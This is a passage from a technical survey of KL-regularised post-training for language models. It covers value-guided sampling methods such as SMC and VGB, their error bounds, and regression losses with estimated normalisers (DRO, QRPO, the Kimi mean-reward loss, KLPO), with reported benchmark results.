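treating the sum as a fixed target. At the end of a response the target is r(y)/β. The sum includes rare tokens without having to sample them, so in the example a single update at the shared word takes full account of C. In longer responses, however, the values in the sum are themselves estimates, and their errors pass back towards the start.

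Zhao and colleagues propose contrastive twist learning, which treats π0(s) V(s) as an unnormalised distribution over prefixes of each length and fits it to the distribution of those prefixes under π*. The gradient raises log V on prefixes of responses from π* and lowers it on prefixes drawn from the distribution that the current V defines. This minimises a KL divergence that averages over π*, so the loss is large when V undervalues prefixes that lead to good responses. Such errors are harmful in SMC because it cannot recover a prefix that resampling has removed.

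Contrastive learning is circular because it needs samples from π* to learn how to sample from π*. Rejection sampling can supply them when good responses are common enough. Otherwise, SMC with the current V supplies approximate samples, weighted by the true final reward. A related method, SIXO, trains a classifier to tell whether a prefix came from π* or π0. The classifier's log-odds estimate log W up to a constant.

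Zhao and colleagues compared these methods by their divergence from π*, which few experiments on language models measure. The tasks were writing toxic stories with a small story model, writing one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium, and writing 15 tokens that lead up to a given 10-token continuation (infilling). For stories and reviews, the target multiplies the reference probability of a text by a classifier's probability that it is toxic or a one-star review. For infilling, the second factor is the reference model's probability of the given continuation. All three targets correspond to β = 1, with the logarithm of the second factor as the reward. Each cell gives KL(π || π*) followed by KL(π* || π), for a single guided response without SMC correction. The last two rows are ordinary policies trained with PPO and with distributional policy gradients (DPG), which fit the policy to samples from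 π*.

| Method | Toxic stories | Reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft Bellman | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |

On the first two tasks, guidance with a contrastively trained V comes about as close to π* as training the whole model does. On toxic stories, PPO has the lowest KL(π || π*), which is the divergence it minimises, but it does worse on KL(π* || π). On infilling, every method is far from the target. DPG does best there, probably because exact samples from π* are available, since any longer text sampled from the reference model contains 15 tokens followed by their continuation.

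Measuring these divergences requires log Z, which SMC can estimate. Multiplying the average weights from all steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z. The average logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound on log Z, and repeating the run with one exact sample from π* among the particles gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are close, log Z is known accurately and the SMC sampler must be close to π*.

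The bounds did become tight in a harder version of the toxicity task, where finding one exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of draws. This required resampling and many particles when the reference model was the proposal. The guided proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no visible difference.

### Errors that multiply with length

The earlier lower bounds depend on the Bellman error ε, where 1 + ε is the largest factor by which V(s) can differ from the average of V one step later under the reference policy. If V is correct for complete responses, an error of this size at each of T steps can put V off by a factor of up to (1 + ε)^T at the start. This factor is nearly 14,000 when ε = 0.1 and T = 100, but it stays below e ≈ 2.7 for any T when ε = 1/T.

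The same power appears in the number of particles that Zhu and Lu prove sufficient for SMC with the reference model as the proposal. To bring the output within total variation distance δ of π*, it is enough to have

N = L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ),

where L is the largest factor by which V changes in one step. When ε is of order 1/T, the exponential factor is bounded by a constant, and the total cost of moving N particles through T steps is of order L⁶T²/δ. This is polynomial in T, but the numbers are not reassuring. For L = 2, T = 100 and δ = 0.1, the formula asks for 32,000 particles even if V is exact, and about 12 million at ε = 0.01. These are sufficient numbers, and real samplers may need far fewer.

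With guided proposals, the required number of particles no longer depends on L and falls to one when V is exact. Each weight involves the average of V over the next step under the reference policy. A sampler can compute this average exactly when a step is a single token. When a step is a whole sentence, the sampler has to estimate the average by further sampling, which raises Zhu and Lu's bound on the total computation to order εLT⁵/δ³, up to logarithms.

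A trained network may have a few prefixes with very large errors, which would make any worst-case bound useless. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, require only average accuracy. Their bound on the total variation distance is

√(T² K (1 + D) / N).

K is the largest ratio π*(a|s)/π0(a|s) for a single token, and D bounds the chi-squared divergence between the prefix distributions that W and V imply. In the two-token example, C's last word makes K about 91, which is why a reference-model proposal did so badly there. Golowich and colleagues also show that this proposal needs at least on the order of √T particles even with an exact V. Their modified algorithm avoids this by accepting or rejecting each extension according to its value before adding it to the next set of particles.

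### Why a single guided response stays biased

Guidance with one particle has no weights to compare, so it cannot correct errors in V. Zhu and Lu prove that its total variation distance from π* is at most 2Tε, since each step adds at most 2ε. This upper bound does not establish their conclusion that the method cannot reach arbitrary accuracy unless V is perfect, because the bound is also consistent with zero bias.

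Rohatgi and colleagues supply the missing proof with a counterexample. The reference model writes T letters, choosing *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and the target is the set of strings without a *c*. Under π*, each letter is *a* or *b* with probability one half. Suppose V is correct except that it is 10% too high after every *a*. The guided sampler then chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. This excess is small for one letter but becomes easy to detect over a long string. The total variation distance from π* is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.55 for 1,000. In general, it grows like the error times √T until it approaches one.

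In their other example, the value estimate is correct but one token late. Each response is a string of zeros and ones, the reward is the share of ones, and β = 1/T, so π* chooses a one 73% of the time. The late estimate doesn't depend on the newest digit, so it gives both candidates the same value. The guided sampler therefore reproduces the reference policy, even though V is never off by more than a factor of two.

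Errors do not build up like this if V is the exact value function for some slightly different reward. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this explains why values implied by a trained policy's log-ratios seem to guide generation better than separately trained value networks. Log-ratios satisfy the recursion automatically, as in KLQ, but a network trained by regression may not.

### Correcting the response afterwards

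The Metropolis–Hastings method removes the bias by generating whole guided responses one after another and deciding each time whether to replace the current response. In Zhu and Lu's version, each step of a response draws M candidates from the reference model and picks one in proportion to V. The sampler also records the picked candidate's V divided by the average V of the M candidates, and multiplies these ratios together into a number w. A new response y′ with number w′ replaces the current response y with probability

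min(1, [exp(r(y′)/β)/w′] / [exp(r(y)/β)/w]).

A response with a high reward is therefore likely to replace the current one, unless guidance already made it too common. The averages over M candidates are approximate, but the test is exact because it uses the probability of the whole procedure, including the candidates that the sampler did not pick.

If the averages are exact, exp(r(y)/β)/w is, up to a constant, the product of the factors by which V deviates from its recursion along the response. The acceptance probability is then at least (1 + ε)^(−2(T−1)). For T = 100, this bound is about 0.14 at ε = 0.01 but about 6 × 10⁻⁹ at ε = 0.1, so in the worst case the sampler would almost never accept a proposal.

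In the two-token example with the tenfold error, the shared word's probability is 62% for the first guided response, then 83%, 91% and 93% after one, two and three tests. Each test removes about two-thirds of the remaining error. More generally, when ε is of order 1/T, the number of tests grows like log(1/δ), whereas the SMC bound grows like 1/δ. Each test requires M of order T² candidates at each of T steps, so the total computation is of order L T³ log(1/δ). This bound omits further logarithmic factors and holds except with a small probability of failure. It is better than the SMC bound for high accuracy or large L, but worse for long responses.

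VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can delete tokens as well as add them. It walks on the tree of all prefixes. Half the time it stays where it is, which is a technical device to make the walk settle down. Otherwise, from a prefix s, it moves to one of these neighbours:

- to the longer prefix sa, with probability proportional to π0(a|s) V(sa);
- back to the prefix without its last token, with probability proportional to V(s).

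Errors in V at unfinished prefixes do not bias the result. In the long run, the walk moves from s to sa as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to π0(sa) V(sa). A complete response has only one neighbour, so the time the walk spends there is proportional to π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is its weight under π*. The walk can also recover from the one-token delay, because it can remove a bad digit on the next move.

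The theorem for VGB assumes that V(s) is within a constant factor of W(s) at every prefix. The walk then needs about T² moves, but it ends on a complete response only about once in T attempts, so the total is of order T³. A modified walk reduces this to T². The constant-factor assumption is weaker than Zhu and Lu's. A Bellman error of 1/T keeps V within a factor of e of W. But an estimate that is 50% too high at some prefixes and 50% too low at others can have a large Bellman error and still satisfy the condition for VGB. The exponential lower bound does not apply to such estimates because, in its hard case, small errors accumulate in one direction until V is exponentially wrong.

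VGB's main practical disadvantage is that it must make its moves one after another. SMC can extend all its particles at once, so with enough processors its running time grows only in proportion to T.

### Closeness to the target in experiments

Rohatgi and colleagues trained value networks for the task with the letters a, b and c and measured KL divergence from π*. VGB came closer to π* than one-pass guidance did, and its advantage grew with length. They also used a 500-million-parameter Qwen model to write test cases for Python functions, where they could compare only summary statistics with the target. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 70, against 92 for guidance, and the two were about equal on the types of objects and the number of distinct test cases.

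Golowich and colleagues ran their experiment in a setting where the exact W is available. The reference was a language model with one prompt, and the target was the same model with another. SMC's sampling error rose with the token-level ratio between target and reference when V was exact, and with the inaccuracy of V when that ratio was held fixed. Both conditions in their theorem therefore matter in practice, at least on this task. For diffusion models, *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* reports alignment similar to that of best-of-n with a seventh of the model queries, and to that of rejection sampling with about a twelfth.

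None of these experiments shows a trained value network with a Bellman error of 1/T at every prefix. Zhu and Lu report no experiments, and Rohatgi and colleagues warn that uniform bounds may fail for values learned by regression. In units of reward, the error per step must be no more than about β/T. For β = 0.1 and T = 200 tokens, that is 0.0005, while the full range of rewards may be 1.

The divergences that Zhao and colleagues measured allow a rough check of whether errors could be as small as 1/T. If every step, including the last, is within a factor of 1 + ε, then KL(π || π*) for a single guided response is at most 2T log(1 + ε), which is just under 2 nats at ε = 1/T. The contrastive results on toxic stories and reviews, at 1.11 and 0.55 nats, are compatible with errors that small, though they do not prove that every prefix meets the condition. The infilling results imply larger errors,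 because even the best value-based method had an average divergence of 20.3 nats over 15 tokens. That requires an ε of at least 0.97 somewhere, about 15 times 1/T.

Guidance can still be useful when the condition is not met. Golowich and colleagues found that SMC with 32 particles was more accurate than best-of-32 on most problems in Math500, a set of competition mathematics questions. But more accurate value estimates were not associated with more correct answers, and estimates further from W often produced better results. This may be because an estimate that exaggerates the differences between prefixes concentrates the particles on solutions that are likely to succeed, even though it distorts the distribution.

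## Regression with an estimated normaliser

Value-guided sampling leaves the model's weights alone and needs extra computation for every response. Regression moves the work into training. It starts from the logarithm of the Gibbs formula, which holds for every response y to a prompt:

β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) = r(y) − β log Z.

The right side is the reward minus a constant for the prompt. If we knew that constant, every scored response would give a target for the policy's log-ratio. Least squares could then fit the policy to these targets by minimising the average of

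(r(y) − c − β log(π(y)/π0(y)))²,

where c stands for β log Z. In the running example at β = 0.1, c is 0.546, and the targets for the log-ratios of A, B and C are −5.46, −0.46 and 4.54. DPO and REBEL use the same condition but compare two responses, so that c cancels. A method that keeps c can learn from single responses, such as a log of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

As with KLQ's condition, the responses can come from any source, as long as they cover the possible ones. A policy gradient computed from old samples must multiply each one by π/μ, where μ is the policy that generated it, and this ratio can be very large for a long response. Zhang shows that the regression gradient is the same expression without the ratio.

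The disadvantage is that errors in c can now affect the policy. Policy-gradient methods can ignore c because a constant averages out over samples from the current policy. Here, an error in c has no effect on average at the first update after sampling, but its effect can grow with each further update on the same batch, as π moves away from the policy that generated the batch.

### Policy mirror descent

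Many regression methods use the policy that generated the latest batch as the reference for the next update. If each update were exact, round t + 1 would give

πt+1(y) ∝ πt(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This procedure is policy mirror descent with the KL divergence. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin described in 1983, is a general optimisation method in which each step balances improvement against a divergence from the current point.

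With a fixed reward, the exponents add up as they do in REBEL, so after t steps

πt(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(t r(y)/β).

Taking t exact steps at strength β gives the same policy as taking one step from π0 at strength β/t. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the sequence of policies converges to π0 conditioned on giving an optimal response. In the running example with β = 1, C has probability 0.94 after ten steps and 0.9996 after twenty.

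Small steps make the normaliser much easier to estimate. With 16 samples from π0, the standard error of the estimate of Z is 6% of Z at β = 1 but more than twice Z at β = 0.1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard error at β = 1 can't exceed 13% of Z with 16 samples, whatever the current policy. But replacing one step at β = 0.1 with ten at β = 1 requires ten rounds of generation and training. Developers often choose steps much larger than those at β = 1, so they still need a way to deal with Z.

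### Estimating the constant from a group

The obvious way to estimate log Z is to draw n responses to the prompt, average exp(r/β) over them and take the logarithm. This estimate is too low in expectation, although the average itself is an unbiased estimate of Z.

In the running example with β = 0.1, the true value of c is 0.546, but no group of 16 responses can give an estimate between 0.50 and 0.72. A group that contains no C gives an estimate between 0 and 0.50, depending on how many responses are B, and a group with at least one C gives 0.72 or more.

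Z is harder to estimate when rewards have a long upper tail. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate at β = 0.1 would take about 10^40 samples if rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

With only one response per prompt, the estimate equals that response's own reward, so the target log-ratio is always zero and the estimate is useless. A leave-one-out estimate computes c for each response using only the others in its group, so it needs at least two responses per prompt.

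### Learning the constant with a value network

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) replaces the constant c with a second network V(x), which predicts it from the prompt, and minimises the squared error over the policy and V together. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that π* and β log Z are the only pair with zero loss if the data can contain exactly the responses that π0 can produce. The algorithm doesn't have to link the two networks, because requiring the policy's probabilities to sum to one determines V.

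V resembles the baseline in a policy gradient, but removing it would bias the update, since the data come from other policies. Richemond and colleagues bound the effect of an inaccurate V. Let πV be the policy that minimises the loss for a fixed V, and let e be the difference between V and the best constant for that policy. Then, for every response,

|log(πV/π*)| ≤ (2/β) × the largest value of |e (1 − πV/μ)|.

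At β = 0.1, if V is off by 0.05, the resulting error is at most 1 nat when πV makes no response more than twice as likely as it is in the data. If πV makes some response ten times as likely, the bound rises to 9 nats. The factor 1 − πV/μ is zero when the policy matches the data, so the constant does not matter in that case.

Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models on scored responses from UltraFeedback, with one response per training example. The baseline was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also learns from single ratings but assumes the normaliser is the same for all prompts in a batch. A PaLM 2 model judged the outputs. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with KTO at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion.

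In shorter runs with the smaller model, DRO beat the supervised starting model 76.6% of the time with separate policy and value networks, but only 55.5% of the time when the two shared parameters. The results support learning a separate constant for each prompt, but they don't establish that DRO is the best way to use the data, because the experiments included no comparison with DPO or an online method.

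### Choosing a reward with a known normaliser

Z depends only on the distribution of rewards under π0, so a reward with a known distribution has a known normaliser. Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, replaces each reward with its percentile F(y), the share of reference responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1 for responses from π0, and

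Z = ∫ exp(u/β) du = β (exp(1/β) − 1), with u running from 0 to 1.

This is the same for every prompt and every reward model. At β = 0.1 it gives Z ≈ 2,203 and c ≈ 0.770.

The algorithm estimates F(y) by scoring a few reference responses to each prompt before training and taking the fraction that score no higher than y. This is far easier than estimating Z. The fraction is between 0 and 1, so no single response can dominate it, and it is an unbiased estimate of F(y) even with one reference response. Zero-mean noise in a regression target does not change the best fit on average.

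However, QRPO's exact normaliser is for a different target, the Gibbs policy for percentiles, under which no response can become more than about 1/β times as likely as under π0. At β = 0.1, this policy's KL divergence from π0 is only 1.3 nats. If A, B and C are again kinds of response with many wordings each, the policy gives C 10%, B 54% and A 37%. Matrenok and colleagues describe the target as close to best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1 this is best-of-11, which gives C 10%, B 58% and A 31%.

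Because the percentile is always between 0 and 1, a given β has the same meaning for every reward model. It also restricts the policy much more than the same β would with a typical reward, which may be why values as low as 0.003 worked well in the experiments.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, using 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and the same reward model throughout. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by length.

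| Model and data | QRPO | DPO | REBEL | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO had a clear advantage with Llama but almost none over SimPO with Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO averaged 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the starting model.

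The reported QRPO models used one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference response, the estimated percentile is always 0 or 1, so the target depends only on whether y scored at least as well as that response. More reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference model itself. They made little difference on Magpie-Air's original responses, which came from a stronger model and mostly ranked near the top anyway.

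### Replacing the constant with the mean reward

Moonshot AI used a simpler approximation to train its Kimi models. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, derive the squared loss with a group estimate of Z, then replace the estimate with the average reward of the sampled responses. They justify this by noting that β log Z approaches the mean reward as β grows. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) keeps the same loss,

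(r(y) − r̄ − β log(π(y)/πold(y)))²,

where πold generated the batch and r̄ is the average reward of its responses to the prompt.

We can find the error in this approximation by averaging the optimality condition over responses from the reference:

β log Z = mean reward + β KL(π0 || π*).

The mean-reward method drops the KL term. In the running example at β = 1, the correct constant is 0.073, the sum of a mean reward of 0.055 and a KL term of 0.018, so the omission is small. At β = 0.1, the KL term rises to 0.491 and the correct constant to 0.546, so the mean reward is only a tenth of the constant.

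A constant that is too low makes every target too high. At β = 0.1, the mean-reward targets would multiply the probability of A by 0.58, of B by 86 and of C by 12,700, and the resulting probabilities would sum to 135. No policy can meet these targets, so the least-squares fit trades off the errors between them.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what the compromise is with unlimited samples and a network that can represent any policy. Write Δ(y) for the reward minus the mean reward, and z for the ratio of the new policy to the old one. The best fit satisfies

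β log z + (λ/β) z = Δ(y),

where the constant λ ≥ 0 makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for z gives

z = exp(Δ/β − W((λ/β²) exp(Δ/β))).

W is the Lambert W function, which returns the number w for which w exp(w) equals its input. Its value increases with Δ, so it reduces the probabilities of high-reward responses the most. The Gibbs policy instead subtracts the same number, log Z, from r/β for every response.

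In the running example, λ is about 0.0054. The table gives the target log-ratios for each approach and the log-ratios that the mean-reward method obtains.

| | Exact target | Mean-reward target | Best fit to the mean-reward targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5.46 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| B | −0.46 | 4.45 | 1.64 |
| C | 4.54 | 9.45 | 2.55 |

The fit falls furthest below the target for C. The loss weights each squared error by the old policy's probability of that response, so a large error on a rare response adds relatively little to the loss.

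### A hidden chi-squared penalty

The equation for z has the same form as χPO's, which contains β log z + β z. Xu and colleagues prove that the mean-reward solution is exactly the policy that maximises

E[r] − β KL(π || πt) − (λ/2β) χ²(π || πt),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Setting λ = β² would give χPO's penalty. Here λ instead depends on the rewards under the current policy, so the extra penalty adapts during training without anyone setting it.

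The resulting policy moves much less than the Gibbs policy. The table includes QRPO's target for comparison. A, B and C are kinds of response, and all three trained policies use β = 0.1.

| | π0 | Exact Z | Mean reward | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.004 | 0.407 | 0.368 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.057 | 0.466 | 0.537 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.939 | 0.127 | 0.095 |
| Expected reward | 0.055 | 0.968 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
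| Expected reward if C is worthless | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.233 | 0.268 |

The mean-reward policy has a penalised value of 0.284, well below the optimum of 0.546, but it does far better than the Gibbs policy if the reward model is wrong about C. This protection weakens over repeated rounds. A second mean-reward update, starting from the policy produced by the first, already raises the probability of C to 50%.

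For rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, Xu and colleagues find that λ approaches β p(1 − p) as β becomes small, where p is the current success rate. The weight on the chi-squared divergence therefore approaches p(1 − p)/2 rather than zero. They also find that an exact update multiplies the probability of a failure by about exp(−1/β)/p, while the mean-reward update multiplies it by about exp(−p/β).

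The mean-reward update is therefore conservative when the model rarely succeeds. At β = 0.05 and p = 1/16, the exact update cuts the failure rate from 94% to about three in a hundred million, while the mean-reward update cuts it only to 20%. At p = 1/2, the mean-reward update makes a drastic change too, cutting the failure rate from 50% to about 0.002%.

The restraint is strongest at low p, even though the weight p(1 − p)/2 is largest at p = 1/2, because making an unlikely success certain requires a much larger change in probability. A policy that always succeeds has a chi-squared divergence of (1 − p)/p from the current one, so its penalty is (1 − p)²/2. The penalty offsets nearly half of the gain in reward when p is close to zero, but only a quarter at p = 1/2.

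Like the exact update, the mean-reward update preserves the relative probabilities of different correct answers. If each step is computed without error, repeating either update converges to π0 conditioned on success, but the mean-reward update converges more slowly.

### What 16 samples do to each target

With few samples, the cautious update also has more stable targets. The table gives the leave-one-out targets for the log-ratio when a group of 16 responses contains one success and β = 0.05.

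| | Estimated Z | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| The success | 20 | 20 |
| Each of the 15 failures | −17.3 | −1.3 |
| Sum over the group | −239 | 0 |

The target for the success is the same with the mean reward as with the estimated Z, because the other 15 responses all have a reward of 0. This target, a 490-million-fold increase in probability, is far too high. The targets for the failures differ. The upward and downward targets balance with the mean reward, but with the estimated Z they add up to a large reduction in the probability of the responses the model has just produced. The lost probability may go to responses that nobody has scored.

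The targets also vary greatly from group to group. If the true success rate is 1%, the exact target for a failure is −15.4. But 85% of groups of 16 contain no success, and their estimated target is 0. In a group with one success, the estimated target for a failure is −17.3. The mean-reward target only changes from 0 to −1.3 in the same two cases.

Xu and colleagues use this to show that the failure rate after one round of training is at most (1 − η) times the old failure rate plus an error term, where η is the fractional improvement from an ideal update. At β = 0.05 and p = 1/16, η is 0.78 for the mean-reward method and almost exactly 1 for the exact normaliser. The error term accounts for limited samples, incomplete optimisation and errors in the targets, and it grows with the size of the log-ratios that the policy has to fit. In this example, the largest ideal log-ratio is 2.5 in absolute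 value for the mean-reward method and 17.2 for the exact one. The analysis assumes a finite set of policies that includes the ideal update.

The estimated Z becomes reliable once a group has more than about 1/p responses, which is 100 when the success rate p is 1%. The mean-reward method has the better error bound for smaller groups, but the estimated Z can have the better one for larger groups. The bound on the squared error is then of order 1 for the estimated Z and p²/β² for the mean reward, which is 100 at p = 1/2 and β = 0.05. Because these are upper bounds, they don't show which method is better on easy prompts. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting β to each prompt's success rate, but leave this for later work.

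With more samples, the mean-reward method gets closer to its own target, which has the hidden chi-squared penalty, rather than to the Gibbs policy. The resulting error never disappears, which matters to a developer who wants π* at a particular β, but much less to one who plans many rounds and mainly wants to raise accuracy.

### Results on competition mathematics

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems with rewards of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. In each round, they generated 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and used them for 16 updates, so by the last update the samples came from a policy 15 updates old. The scores are averages over the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with 32 attempts per problem. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole response instead of each token's. The last row gives the best of the tested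 values of β.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.80 | 32.24 |
| GSPO | 13.75 | 43.96 |
| Policy gradient on fresh samples | 18.49 | – |
| Mean-reward regression | 19.58 | 44.01 |

The mean-reward method beat GRPO by 5.8 points on the smaller model and 11.8 on the larger one. With estimated Z, training was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β, as the analysis predicts. At 7 billion parameters, the mean-reward method also had the highest rate of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts, so it achieved higher average accuracy without reducing variety.

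Part of the regression's lead over GRPO seems to come from GRPO's difficulty with old samples. On the smaller model, a policy gradient on fresh samples scored 18.49, about one point below the regression's best result. That gap means little, because the regression's own score varied from 17.55 to 19.58 depending on β. At 30 billion parameters, GSPO almost exactly matched the regression, which suggests that better handling of old samples can achieve the same gain without regression.

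Xu and colleagues report a 4.6-fold speed-up over the policy gradient on fresh samples. The speed-up comes from generating responses in larger batches, which cut generation time from 0.051 to 0.006 milliseconds per token. The updates took about the same time. GRPO ran with the same large batches, so the figure is not a speed advantage over GRPO.

These rewards came from verifying answers, not from human preferences, so the experiments can't show whether the hidden chi-squared penalty reduces over-optimisation of a learned reward model, as it does in the three-response example. Kimi K2's training did include less certain rewards for tasks such as creative writing. The model compared its own responses in pairs against written criteria, and the resulting scores served as rewards in the same loss.

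### Fitting the constant during training

KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), the framework that Zhang proposes, puts back the term that the mean-reward method drops. For any current policy π and sampling policy μ, the constant that minimises the squared loss is

c = mean reward + β KL(μ || π).

This is the earlier identity with the sampling policy as the reference and the current policy in place of π*. When training on a batch starts, π equals μ and c is the mean reward. As π approaches the Gibbs policy, c approaches β log Z, so in the running example c would rise from 0.055 to 0.546. With c fitted this way, the loss is proportional to the variance of r − β log(π/μ) across responses to the same prompt. Its minimiser is again the Gibbs policy, without a hidden chi-squared penalty.

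For a group of responses, the variance is proportional to the average squared difference between pairs, which is REBEL's loss. Zhang derives several other methods from the same regression. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) uses a response's win rate as the reward and sets the constant to 1/2, while a related method, GPO, uses a preference score and sets it to zero. Both methods use the fixed constant as a practical approximation, since regression with the exact normaliser gives the ideal update.

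A single response has no variance, so this version still needs at least two responses per prompt. Sampling a second response is slow for agents whose tasks take many minutes, so Zhang's main proposal applies the regression to each token. The reward for a token is its advantage, the change in expected final reward when the sampling policy μ chooses it. Advantages average to zero under μ, so the fitted constant is β times the KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which can be computed by summing over the vocabulary.

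The advantages are unknown, but the algorithm can use the final reward R instead. For a token a after the prefix s, let ℓ be the log-ratio log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)). The update follows the gradient ∇log π(a|s), minus the average of that gradient over tokens drawn from μ, scaled by R − βℓ. With this subtraction, the noise in R adds variance but no bias, so the algorithm needs only one response per prompt and no value network.

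Computing that average exactly requires the sampler's full next-token distribution at every position, which takes a lot of storage. Storing a few extra tokens drawn from the distribution takes less space, and the gradient stays unbiased if the draws are independent of the token in the response. Storing only the most likely tokens also saves space, but it underestimates the KL divergence and biases the gradient.

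The token-level version targets a policy other than π*, because it improves each token as if μ would generate the rest, as the first improvement in KLQ does. In the two-token example at β = 0.1, one exact step therefore leaves C at 7%. A second step, with fresh samples, raises it to 92%, close to the 94% under π*.

KLPO handles old samples by comparing each response with the policy version that generated it. This requires storing the version and its sampling probabilities, but there are no importance ratios to clip. A batch from several versions becomes a mixture of regressions, each with its own Gibbs target, so the trained policy is a compromise between these targets that depends on how old the samples are. Errors in the recorded probabilities still shift the log-ratios.

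Zhang reports no experiments and names large-scale evaluation as a next step, so it is unknown whether fitting the constant would work better in practice than using the mean reward. Fitting the constant removes a known error, but Xu and colleagues' analysis suggests that this error helps keep training stable when successes are rare.
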